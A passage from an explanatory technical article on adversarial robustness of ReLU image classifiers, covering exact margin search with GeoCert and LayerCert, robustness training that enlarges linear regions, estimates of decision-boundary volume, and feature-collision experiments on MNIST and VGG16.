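2. The nearest unexplored region begins 0.1 away, across the border at *x* = 2. GeoCert finds no decision boundary there.
3. The next nearest region begins 1 away, across the border at *y* = 0. Any boundary in it must be further away than the one already found, so the search stops with an exact margin of 0.9.

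The search examines only two of the network's seven linear regions. To check only whether the margin exceeds some radius, we can stop once we have ruled out every region within that radius. Xu and colleagues point out that the amount of computation this kind of search needs depends on how many unit borders pass through the searched area, so a small radius can keep it manageable.

*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces a faster search called LayerCert. It starts with the larger regions formed by the network's first layer and divides them further only when necessary. If a rough calculation rules out a decision boundary in one of these larger regions, LayerCert skips everything inside it.

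One experiment compared GeoCert and LayerCert on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 10 to 50 units in each layer. With three layers of 20 units, GeoCert took an average of 212 seconds per image and the fastest version of LayerCert took 23. With three layers of 50 units, every method reached the 30-minute time limit on at least one of the 100 images.

These networks are tiny compared with image networks such as VGG16. Finding the exact margin is NP-hard, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Having few decision regions doesn't necessarily make the margin easier to find, because a network with only two decision regions may still have a huge number of linear regions.

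### Training with larger linear regions

Croce and colleagues also changed the linear regions during training and measured how robust the networks became. They penalized each training image that was too close to the border of its linear region, and separately penalized each image that was misclassified or too close to a decision boundary.

They compared this with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and allowing each pixel value to change by 2 grey levels. For some images they could prove that no such change would produce an error. For others they found a successful attack. The true accuracy under the worst possible changes lies between the last two columns:

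| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with proof | Accuracy under the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 11.5% | 47.5% |
| Penalties plus adversarial | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Training on a provable bound | 61.1% | 52.0% | 53.4% |

The last row uses a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which trains the network directly on an upper bound for its loss under attack. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly and greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but most images still had no proof. The two methods that made proofs possible lowered ordinary accuracy by about 11 and 14 percentage points. These results date from 2019 and come from a small network, so they are useful for comparing the methods rather than for judging what current networks can achieve.

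In another test, Croce and colleagues removed the penalty on linear regions and kept only the one on decision boundaries. On MNIST, in a network with one hidden layer, the shortest attack they found had an average length of 1.69 with or without the linear-region penalty. The average distance they could prove safe from attack was 0.69 with it and 0.35 without it. Larger linear regions made the margins easier to prove, but the attack results provide no evidence that the margins themselves grew.

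The penalties also helped a general-purpose solver, which had up to two minutes for each of 1,000 MNIST images. On networks with ordinary training, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes in total, so it must have reached the time limit on nearly every image. On networks trained with the penalties, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

This experiment comes close to testing whether fragmentation affects robustness, but it changed linear regions rather than decision regions. A direct test would reduce the number of decision regions during training and then measure the margins. It would also have to check whether the training had moved the nearest boundaries in some other way, since the classifiers on the line show that the number of regions and the margin can change separately.

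### The amount of boundary near an image

Burfitt and colleagues estimate how much decision boundary a network has using a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. A thin layer extending a distance ε on either side of a smooth surface has a volume of about 2ε times the size of the surface. The share of random points that fall in this layer is therefore roughly proportional to the amount of boundary in the space sampled.

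The number of boundary points we count depends on how far from the image we look. Within 1.1 of the image on the line, the one-boundary classifier has one boundary point and the ten-boundary classifier has ten. Within 0.1, the one-boundary classifier still has one, but the ten-boundary classifier has none, so its margin is larger. Counting close to the image therefore gives a better idea of the margin than counting over a wider range.

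For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each pixel value of a sampled point was within about 13 grey levels of the value in a training image, and the attack could change each value by at most 0.64 grey levels. The estimate therefore measures how often a very small attack succeeds on noisy copies of the images. Burfitt and colleagues didn't measure resistance to larger attacks on the images themselves.

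The estimate is a lower bound, because the quick attack used to produce it can miss a nearby boundary. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, and in networks trained for a long time this gradient often rounded to zero at points away from the boundary, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A low estimate for such a network may mean that the attack failed rather than that there is little boundary.

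Burfitt and colleagues also mention a related measure called boundary thickness, which earlier work had linked to adversarial robustness. It is the average distance between points where a network's output reaches a chosen level for one class and points where it reaches that level for another. A network whose output changes gradually from cat to dog has a thicker boundary than one whose output changes abruptly, even if both decision boundaries are in the same place.

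### Large changes that leave the label unchanged

A classifier that labels every input "cat" has a single decision region and no adversarial examples, but it is useless. A margin can also be too large in a classifier with several regions. If an image should stop being a cat after a change of size 1, but the network's boundary is at distance 5, the network mislabels everything in between.

*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik) shows how ReLU networks can be insensitive to large changes. Changing a ReLU unit's input from −1 to −100 has no effect on the rest of the network, because the unit outputs zero in both cases. If two images produce the same outputs in one layer, the outputs of every later layer also match, so the images get identical class scores.

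When images have many pixels, it is easy to find changes that leave every class score the same. Li, Zhang and Malik trained an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 256 units in its first hidden layer. Keeping each active unit's output fixed removes at most one dimension, so at least 784 − 256 = 528 dimensions remain. The image can move in any of these dimensions without changing any class score, as long as the inactive units stay off. The resulting images all lie in the same linear region and have the same label.

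One experiment started with an image of a digit other than 7 and changed it until the first layer's outputs nearly matched those for a 7. This was done five times, each time with a different inactive unit pushed as far below zero as possible. The network labelled all 2,000 random mixtures of the five resulting images as 7 with a reported confidence of 1.0, although the five images clearly didn't look like 7s.

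This experiment also produces adversarial examples, since the changes made the classifier mislabel the original digit. The mixtures show that these errors fill a continuous area instead of occurring at isolated points. The five images were an average of 1.28 apart, compared with 10.21 for pairs of ordinary MNIST images.

Much of the difference between the five images was in fine detail that people hardly notice, so Li, Zhang and Malik repeated the experiment on VGG16 with images assembled from patches of real photographs, which made the differences easier to see. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a set of images that the network labelled "cleaver", with an average confidence of 0.80 across the mixtures. These images were on average about a quarter as far apart as two ordinary ImageNet photographs.

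They suggest measuring the size of these areas around training images to find where the network needs more data, and adding a training penalty that makes the areas smaller, whereas Croce and colleagues try to make linear regions larger. The two aims could be compatible because the penalties that Croce and colleagues use disappear beyond a chosen distance, so extending a region further earns no reward. That distance would have to be short enough that the correct label stays the same within it.
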